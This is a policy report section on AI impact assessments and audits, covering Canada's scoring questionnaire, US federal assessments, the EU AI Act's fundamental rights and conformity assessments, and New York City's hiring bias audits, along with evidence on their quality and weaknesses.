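AI impact assessments developed from privacy impact assessments. In the 1990s, privacy officials in Canada, New Zealand and Australia adapted environmental assessment to government databases. The GDPR made one version compulsory in the EU in 2018, and *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) counts it as a type of privacy impact assessment.

Also in 2018, Dillon Reisman and three colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. An agency would publicly list its automated systems, assess each one for unfairness and bias, and publish the results before buying it. Outside researchers would have access to the system, and the public could comment and challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. Governments that have since taken up the idea kept the self-assessment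 but differ in how much of this outside scrutiny they included.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was among the first countries to make such an assessment compulsory across its national government. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The directive covers systems that make decisions alone or help officials make them, if the decisions affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments are supposed to fill in the assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built.

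The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer is worth points. The last column of the table shows the scores for a hypothetical system that screens claims for disability benefits.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
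| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **98** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | 59 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **63** |

The raw impact score is 98 out of 169, or 58%. The mitigation score is 63 out of 77, or 82%. A department whose mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum deducts 15% from its raw score, so this department's score falls to 83.3 out of 169, or 49.3%.

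The percentage determines the impact level. Scores up to 25% put a system at level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% at level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at level III (high), and higher scores at level IV (very high). The deduction therefore moves the benefits system from level III to level II. If its raw score had been 60%, the deduction would have lowered the score only to 51%, and the system would have stayed at level III.

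The level matters because it determines which safeguards the department must provide. These are some of the requirements as they stood before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
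| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

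At level III, a person would have to make the final decision on every disability claim, and the head of the department would have to approve the system. Neither rule applies at level II. Departments earn points for safeguards such as audit trails, privacy protection and procedures for checking data. Rewarding these is reasonable, but none of them reliably catches an individual claim that the software has misread, whereas an official making the final decision might.

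The deduction is also all or nothing. With 61 mitigation points instead of 63, the department would have had 79% of the maximum, received no deduction and remained at level III. A department just below the threshold has a strong incentive to find one more safeguard, whether or not it is the one its clients most need. Consultation, for example, is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that skipped it but had full marks for its other safeguards would have 67 points, or 87%, and still get the deduction.

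Another rule requires a department to select the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because a department should get no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For the risk questions, however, it rewards ignorance with a lower risk score. Suppose the benefits department had only 61 mitigation points, but could not answer questions about its data worth 14 risk points. Its raw score would fall from 98 to 84, which is 49.7% of the maximum, and the system would be at level II without any deduction. Assigning the highest score to unknown risks would give the department a reason to find the answers.

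A low impact level can also remove the notice that another safeguard depends on. Canada's employment department uses machine learning to identify older unemployment insurance claims that officers probably don't need to recalculate, so that officers have more time for active claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system, based on an earlier version of the questionnaire, gave it 30 risk points and placed it at level I, so the directive required neither expert review nor notice to claimants. According to the assessment, officers will recalculate a claim if the client inquires about it, but claimants who don't know about the system have little reason to inquire.

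Canadian officials have revised the questionnaire several times in response to problems like these. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists departments' reasons for automation and the timing of publication among the challenges. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a 2023 update added questions about why a department wants to automate, and the 2025 update added more detailed questions about impacts and more space to explain them. The amended directive also strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Departments' existing systems were due to comply by 24 June 2026, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

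### The American assessment

Under memorandum M-25-21, US federal agencies decide whether each use of AI is high-impact, rather than calculating a score. If it is, the agency must write a full assessment before deploying it. Other uses need no assessment. The assessment has seven parts. The right-hand column shows what an agency might write about hypothetical software that summarises medical records for officers who decide disability claims.

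| Part of the assessment | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes | Officers now read a file in 50 minutes on average and should need 30 |
| Quality and suitability of the data and model | Tested on 3,000 old files, few of them handwritten |
| Potential effects of using AI and of not using it | A missed diagnosis could cost someone a pension; without the software, claimants will keep waiting seven months |
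| When and how the agency will reassess | Every year, and after each change of model |
| Costs | $2 million a year, against $3 million of staff time |
| Results of an independent review within the agency | A reviewer from another division wants a test on handwritten files |
| Acceptance of the risk | Signature of the head of the disability programme |

The third part is a useful addition to the usual list of dangers. An official who considers only what the software might do wrong will overlook the people already waiting seven months. The comparison also makes it harder to exaggerate a benefit, because the agency has to know how long officers take now.

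The sixth part is much weaker than AI Now's proposal. The reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but belongs to the same agency and may have the same superiors. Agencies also don't have to publish the assessment. Instead, the public gets an entry in a yearly inventory of federal AI, which records, for high-impact uses, whether the agency has done an assessment.

These requirements therefore depend on the initial classification, which the agency also makes. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced individual uses from one year's inventory to the next. The entries often lacked permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked the doubtful pairs by hand. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 (about one in six) were no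 longer classed as high-impact in 2025, so the agencies did not have to report an impact assessment for them.

The definition had hardly changed, since the new category covers the same kinds of effects as the two it replaced. Agencies may have labelled some of the 44 too cautiously in 2024 and been right to correct them. But outsiders can seldom tell, because most of the entries contained no reason or only a stock sentence. The form made it easy to omit a reason, because an agency had to justify the change in writing if it labelled a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but not if it chose "not high-impact".

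Reporting also varied greatly between agencies. Das and colleagues compared responses to four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. A single agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. The inventories can't show how good the underlying assessments are, but they suggest that reporting depends more on the agency's habits than on the software's risks. Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

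### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The amending law postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for the uses listed in Annex III. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advises businesses to treat the amendments mainly as extra time, not as a material relaxation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, calls them "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". "Extra time" is a fair description for a company's lawyers, but the delay also means that a benefit claim could go through an unassessed system in 2027, and "rollback" is closer to the truth for the person making that claim.

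The duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use any high-risk system from Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, such as software that helps to run a power grid. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The council must therefore do an assessment for its benefits software, and a bank must do one for its loan scoring. The supermarket chain does not have to do one for its hiring tool, but the council would if it used the same tool to recruit staff, even though a rejected applicant loses as much in either case.

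The council's assessment must have six parts:

1. the procedures in which the council will use the software
2. how long and how often it intends to use it
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific harms that those people may suffer
5. how staff will oversee the software
6. what the council will do if the harms occur, including who is in charge and how people can complain.

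The third and fourth parts are the core of the document. "Benefit claimants" would be a poor answer to the third, because it doesn't single out people with two jobs. For the fourth, the council must take into account the information the provider supplies with the system. If the provider has never tested the software on irregular earnings, the council may not learn about the problem from the instructions, and Article 27 does not require the council to run its own tests.

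The list does not require the council to describe the expected benefits or explain why it needs AI at all. An honest assessment could therefore describe serious harms in detail without mentioning any benefits that might justify them. The GDPR partly fills this gap, because the council will usually also have to justify its use of personal data. If its data protection assessment already covers part of what Article 27 requires, the new assessment only has to cover the rest.

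The council may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one the provider has already done. This saves a small council a lot of work, but it is risky if the earlier assessment covered a place with different kinds of claimants. The council has to update the assessment when any of its elements changes or goes out of date.

When the council has finished the assessment, it notifies the national authority that supervises the AI Act and submits a completed template. Under the Act, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, must write this template as a questionnaire and may turn it into an automated tool. Public bodies must also put a summary of their findings in an EU database, although the entries on policing and migration are not public. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the council begins using the system, so a careless assessment might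 go unnoticed until somebody complains.

### Methods and duties elsewhere

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment are both voluntary. In HUDERIA, assessors first examine the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. They then involve the people affected, in a separate stage, before grading each harm by its scale, the number of people it reaches, how reversible it is and how probable. The last stage is a plan to reduce the harms. UNESCO wrote its tool mainly for public bodies that buy AI. It begins with screening questions, followed by an assessment against the principles in UNESCO's recommendation. Both methods give affected people a larger role than Article 27 does, and would take a small council much longer to complete than an Article 27 assessment.

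A law Colorado passed in 2024 required most private companies that use high-risk systems, including employers, to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. It would have covered the supermarket's hiring tool. But in 2025, before any company had to comply, legislators postponed the law's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, so it is more useful as an example of how to design such a duty than as evidence of how one works in practice.

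South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers businesses that offer products or services based on "high-impact" AI, a category defined in the Act. These businesses must make efforts to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. This duty is hard to enforce because a company can always claim to have tried. The Act also creates a commercial incentive, which may prove more effective, by requiring public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to products that have been assessed.

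### Evidence on the quality of assessments

Researchers know more about the quality of impact assessments in Canada than elsewhere, because Canadian departments publish them. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of which concerned immigration. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helped to run the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved in five years but were still uneven. He said many of the early ones came from IT departments, whose staff knew the software but had little background in human rights or law. Deshaies was judging a process he was responsible for, but his explanation is plausible, since most of the questionnaire is not about technology.

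Twenty-two assessments seems a small number for a national government. In November 2025, Canada published a register of its AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 409 entries from 42 institutions. This doesn't mean that departments skipped almost 400 assessments, because the register appeared more than a year after Kaye's count, 44% of its systems were still in development, and 86% were for internal use. An internal chatbot that finds documents, for example, makes no decision about a client and needs no assessment. However, a tool for internal users may still influence such decisions, and the entries rarely mention how officials combine its output with their own judgement.

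*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single assessment. It examines the immigration department's assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. The department rated the software's effects on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and its answers put the system at level II. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, so the assessment contained little about which features the software uses or how the sorting affects the handling of an application.

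The system did have an expert review, by Canada's National Research Council. The council found that the model was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, and praised it as transparent. It also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the simpler kind because it was easier to explain. The review was useful but narrow, because it concentrated on how the department had built and tested the model, not on how officers made their decisions.

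The researchers then compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five online forums about Canadian immigration. A computer analysis sorted the posts into 42 groups. Three of these, containing about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. People in these groups were trying to work out why officers had refused them, how much money they needed in the bank and how long they would wait. Several mentioned waits of more than a year. The posts come from people who chose to write about their problems, and they cannot show that the software caused any refusal or delay. However, the posts show that an assessment can be complete by the government's standards and still be of no use to the people it is about.

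Published assessments have helped some of those people's lawyers. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that one assessment of a system for youth work permits came with an unusually revealing analysis of the system's effects by gender and age. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the software categorised applicants. The department had rarely released such documents before, even when lawyers requested them.

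*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested three existing impact assessment forms with 38 university students. The students played roles such as product manager, and each team completed one form for an imagined generative AI system. The exercise made some of them more aware of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility, but they also doubted whether the forms would help them foresee and prevent harm. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the forms from the effect of spending a class talking about risk.

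*Privy* (2025) had a stronger design. The researchers asked 24 people who worked on AI products, none of them privacy experts, to write privacy assessments for two invented products. They randomly assigned half to use a fixed template and half to use a version in which a language model helped them. Thirteen privacy experts then judged the assessments without knowing which version had produced them. They considered the assessments good overall, and better when the language model had helped. With twelve people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the experiment suggests that a good tool can partly make up for a lack of expertise.

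These experiments could hardly detect a separate problem, lack of motivation. The participants in *Privy* received $150 for a 90-minute session, and no product launch depended on what they wrote. A manager who has promised a launch by March may write a much less thorough assessment with the same tool.

Researchers also tend to measure an impact assessment's quality by asking people to rate its text. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), for instance, annotators with legal or AI engineering backgrounds rated the benefits, risks and safeguards produced in 15 workshops on scales such as plausibility, novelty and severity. The annotators agreed fairly well, but such ratings can't establish whether the predicted harms will occur or whether the assessment missed others that will. A better test would compare the harms predicted in a hundred three-year-old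 assessments with the complaints, appeals and court cases that followed.

### Where assessments fall short

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in 2021 that an "impact" is something assessors construct to measure, and that it can differ greatly from the harm people experience. The visa system is a good example. In Canada's scheme, level II means that the effects are moderate and probably reversible, and a refused visa seems reversible because the applicant can apply again. One woman in the forums wanted her parents to be with her when her baby was born in November. If the department reverses its decision and grants their visas in January, they will still have missed the birth.

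Any measure of impact leaves something out, but Canada's levels give departments a fixed rule about when a person must make the final decision. It is better to keep correcting the levels than to drop them. The department could add a question about events that applicants will miss if they have to wait, and could check whether "moderate" was the right level by looking at refusals that officers later overturned. It could do both during the regular updates that Canada's rules already require.

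Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, raised a different concern in 2021 about assessments by private companies. A company may comply symbolically, producing documents that look like an assessment while the project goes ahead unchanged. If regulators and courts accept such documents as proof of good conduct, the company may be safer from criticism than before. The stock sentences in the US inventories suggest that public agencies do something similar.

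Selbst nevertheless defended assessments. He argued that even if they do not change a company's decisions, they record what it knew, what it tested and which alternatives it rejected, and lawmakers can use these records to write better rules. This argument is good where outsiders can read the records. It applies well to Canada, where Tao and other lawyers have learned from published assessments. It applies much less to US agencies, which may never release their assessments, and only partly to the EU, where the authority receives the completed template but the public sees at most a summary.

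Affected people have a much smaller part in the three government schemes than AI Now proposed. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, although the Act's recitals suggest involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate. M-25-21 has a separate provision on feedback from users and the public, which also applies only where appropriate. For the visa system, the Canadian department consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, among others. Immigration lawyers know the rules better than their clients do, but they mostly hear from people who can afford to hire them.

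*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) provides some evidence that ordinary people can contribute more to a technical document than officials sometimes claim. Its researchers gave AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a full assessment report or a short card with the main risks and benefits, and asked them to write an email for or against a system, such as a checkout that recognises customers' bodies. Among both specialists and the public, people with the card wrote better emails in less time. Two of the paper's contributors graded the emails, which could have biased the results, although they agreed in 85% of cases.

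Consultation can also be useful without being technical. If the council had shown a one-page description of its fraud tool to twenty claimants, including some with two jobs, one would probably have pointed out that their earnings change every week and that this is not a sign of fraud.

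## Audits and conformity assessments

A council that writes its own impact assessment can decide which harms to discuss. Auditors and anyone carrying out a conformity assessment have less freedom because they work to criteria fixed in advance. The value of their findings still depends on who chose them, who pays them and what they could examine.

### Degrees of independence

In an internal check, the developer's own staff examine the system. In a commissioned check, a customer or a firm hired by the audited body examines it. In this report, a check is independent only if outsiders do it and the audited body neither chooses nor pays them, as with a government inspector or a newspaper. Companies use "independent" more loosely, often for any outside firm.

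| Check | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer | Code, training data, test results | Checkers depend on the developer for their jobs |
| By a customer | The customer | Its own records, the product's results, the vendor's documents | The vendor may refuse to explain how the product works |
| By a hired firm | The audited body | Whatever the contract allows | The firm wants to be hired again |
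| Independent | Somebody else, such as a government or newspaper | Public records and the product's results, unless a law grants more | Causes are hard to establish from outside |

Auditors who are independent of a developer often have less access than internal ones. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that internal audits help developers improve a product as they build it. Outsiders don't find these audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

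In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. They couldn't see its formula, so they compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with records of later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS disputed the method. An auditor with access to the formula could have investigated which inputs produced the gap.

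Firms hired to audit an AI system may get more access to it than journalists do, but the client sets the terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that AI developers have given outside evaluators restricted access to model details and very little time.

### Conformity assessment step by step

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the firm that makes the hiring tool will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment covers Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 8 is a general duty to meet the other requirements, taking into account the system's purpose and the state of the art.

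| Article | Subject | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The firm identifies foreseeable harms, such as ranking women too low, and reduces them |
| 10 | Data | The CVs used for training and testing suit the people who will apply |
| 11 | Technical documentation | An authority can judge from the file whether the tool complies |
| 12 | Record-keeping | The tool automatically logs relevant events |
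| 13 | Information for deployers | The instructions state how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter can understand, ignore or overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool works consistently and resists tricks such as hidden text in a CV |

The firm also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It then compiles technical documentation describing the tool's purpose and design, the origin of its data and its test results, including signed and dated test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. In 2026 the European Union extended this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

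The firm can do the assessment itself, through a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its own documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. Any testing should already have happened, so the firm could complete these steps without running new tests.

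The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. An authority can ask for the documentation later, but nobody outside the firm has to read it before the first sale.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for the work, often a private testing company. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues to monitor the management system after approving it. It has more power than most hired auditors. It can demand the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model.

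However, the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which makes this a commissioned check under the definition above, although the government can withdraw the designation of a body that does poor work. One exception is that a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body when a biometric system for the police or immigration authorities needs outside assessment. Another is that the 2026 amendments make the Commission responsible for certain systems that need an outside assessor, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

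### Which systems need an outside assessor

For most of the uses that people associate with high-risk AI, the law requires no outside assessor.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for recruitment, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts, apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
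| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that providers of hiring, education and welfare systems follow internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Verma and colleagues mistakenly include these systems among those that notified bodies must evaluate before deployment. The software that reads shoppers' emotions, by contrast, counts as biometric, so its provider may need a notified body.

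EU lawmakers explained in a recital that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, so outside assessment of AI systems outside that field should be limited at first. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that knows how to test lifts may know nothing about discrimination in hiring. But as a result, an outsider may examine the AI in a lift, while a local council's fraud-screening tool can stop people's housing benefit after being assessed only by its developer.

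The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the law covering the product lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. Notified bodies for these products may also assess the AI if their independence and competence have already been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

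### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews each standard before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider no longer has to argue about what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short.

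The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October.

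EN 18286 covers the quality management system in Article 17 of the AI Act, not the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A firm that follows the standard can presume that its procedures comply, but not that its hiring tool's data, accuracy or human oversight do. CEN-CENELEC therefore exaggerates in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) when it says that the standard "changes everything". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists separate drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets.

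The finished standards may also leave the hardest choices to providers. According to *AI Risk Management*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, the draft standard on risk requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels. If the final text is the same, two makers of fraud-screening software could both comply even if one accepted ten times as many wrongly stopped payments as the other. DIN was collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026.

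To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on a draft that does well in public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The bodies will address the comments in the next version, so if a civil society group finds a serious gap, providers may rely on the flawed version before it is fixed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is. Transparency and inclusiveness matter here because a standard that gives a presumption of conformity works almost like a law, though no parliament votes on it.

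The standards also affect who assesses a system. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body until there are standards for those systems. After that, a provider that follows the standards in full can assess its own system instead. Finishing the standards will therefore make assessments more consistent, but it will also make them less independent for some systems.

### New York City's compulsory bias audit

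New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of requiring an audit before a system is used. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must also notify candidates about the tool and can face civil penalties. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

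"Independent" has a weaker meaning here than in the definition above. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor and pays for the audit.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

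US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have used 0.80 as a rule of thumb since 1978, and treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is less reliable when there are few candidates. In the example, selecting two more women would raise the ratio to 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the example about one time in six. With ten times as many candidates and the same selection rates, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.

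Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.20 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But other laws forbid discrimination, and a rejected candidate could cite the published figure in court, which gives an employer with a poor result a reason not to publish it. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool can identify good workers.

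For the first large study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters relied on it too little for the law to apply. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not explain it, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". The good ratios are equally hard to interpret, because employers with bad ones may have stopped using their tools or failed to publish the results.

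In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit met the strict definition of independence, since the department neither picked nor paid the auditors. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

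These were only possible breaches, but the gap between 17 and one suggests that the department missed violations a more careful reader could have spotted. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know an employer is using it.

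The audit made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. Better enforcement would help more with employers that publish incomplete audits than with null compliance. To reduce null compliance, the city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain why.

### What a fixed formula misses

A fairness audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, suggests that Local Law 144 would miss a good deal even if fully enforced. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the agency's use of TalentClue, a commercial platform that staff use to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit took place after deployment, using data on about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

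Overall, the system looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
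| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An average can hide such gaps. Suppose the supermarket's tool shortlists 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women for full-time jobs, but 10 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for part-time jobs. In total, it shortlists 30 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women. The overall impact ratio is a perfect 1, although women are half as likely as men to be shortlisted for a full-time job.

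The Barcelona data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The cause could be the agency's registration process, its searches or its data preparation. Adding age to New York's list of categories would not reveal such a gap, because a group without candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

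An audit's result can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record of anyone deliberately changing the system. Shortlisting rates also halved for everyone, so the smaller gap may reflect tougher competition rather than fairer treatment.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the disparities. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, even to the agency that uses it. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of who used those filters. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, which might explain some of the disparities.

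The paper contends that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared the system, but it might not have. New York's rules count people selected to move forward in the hiring process, so an auditor could have examined the shortlists rather than the final hires. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an AI auditing company, and recommends continuous evaluation, which would create more work for such companies. The argument against relying on one overall ratio still holds, because it is based on the shortlisting figures.

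Fixed formulas also have advantages. They are cheap to apply, make results comparable, and prevent an auditor from choosing only flattering comparisons. Without them, an auditor could test 20 breakdowns at the usual 5% significance level and would, on average, raise one false alarm about a fair tool. A sensible rule might prescribe a few calculations for everyone and require the auditor to announce any others before seeing the data. For the supermarket, the additional calculations could include breakdowns by age and by full-time or part-time job, and a comparison of its applicants with the local workforce.

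### Audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without testing it seriously. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, writing for the German Marshall Fund in 2022, warned that poorly designed audits could hide or excuse harmful practices. Even an honest audit can mislead if it is narrow and the company advertises it as broad. Critics accused HireVue, a US seller of video interview software, of doing this in 2021. Its auditor had examined one type of assessment, for people early in their careers, but the publicity suggested that the findings applied to the company's assessments in general.

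Companies can also shop around for a favourable audit. If a biased tool has a 50% chance of passing with any one auditor, a vendor that tries three and publishes only the best result has an 87.5% chance of a pass. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The incentives are similar, but the comparison doesn't show how many AI audits are misleading. Buyers may also be more sceptical of an audit of a hiring tool than investors were of a top credit rating.

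Commissioned audits can be useful. A supermarket that hires an auditor because it fears a lawsuit, for example, wants to find the faults. The risk of a lenient audit is greatest when the client mainly needs a certificate to show to somebody else.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to have an official body accredit auditors, so that it can check their competence and exclude bad ones. California passed two laws of this kind in September 2026. Under one, the state will by 2028 designate "independent verification organisations", which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Under the other, AI auditors must register by 2029. Connecticut is planning a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

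Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have auditors take practical tests, as forensic scientists do, including planted cases that look like ordinary work. For instance, an accreditor could send auditors a hiring tool with a known bias and count how many find it. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban auditors from assessing companies in which they own shares and from selling advice to the companies they audit.

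The main objection is that accreditation can come too early. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet. If nobody knows which methods work, an official licence may give weak audits more authority than they deserve, and Connecticut's advantage in court would make that problem more serious. California's designation law also doesn't require anyone to have a system evaluated, so a vendor with a bad tool can choose not to.

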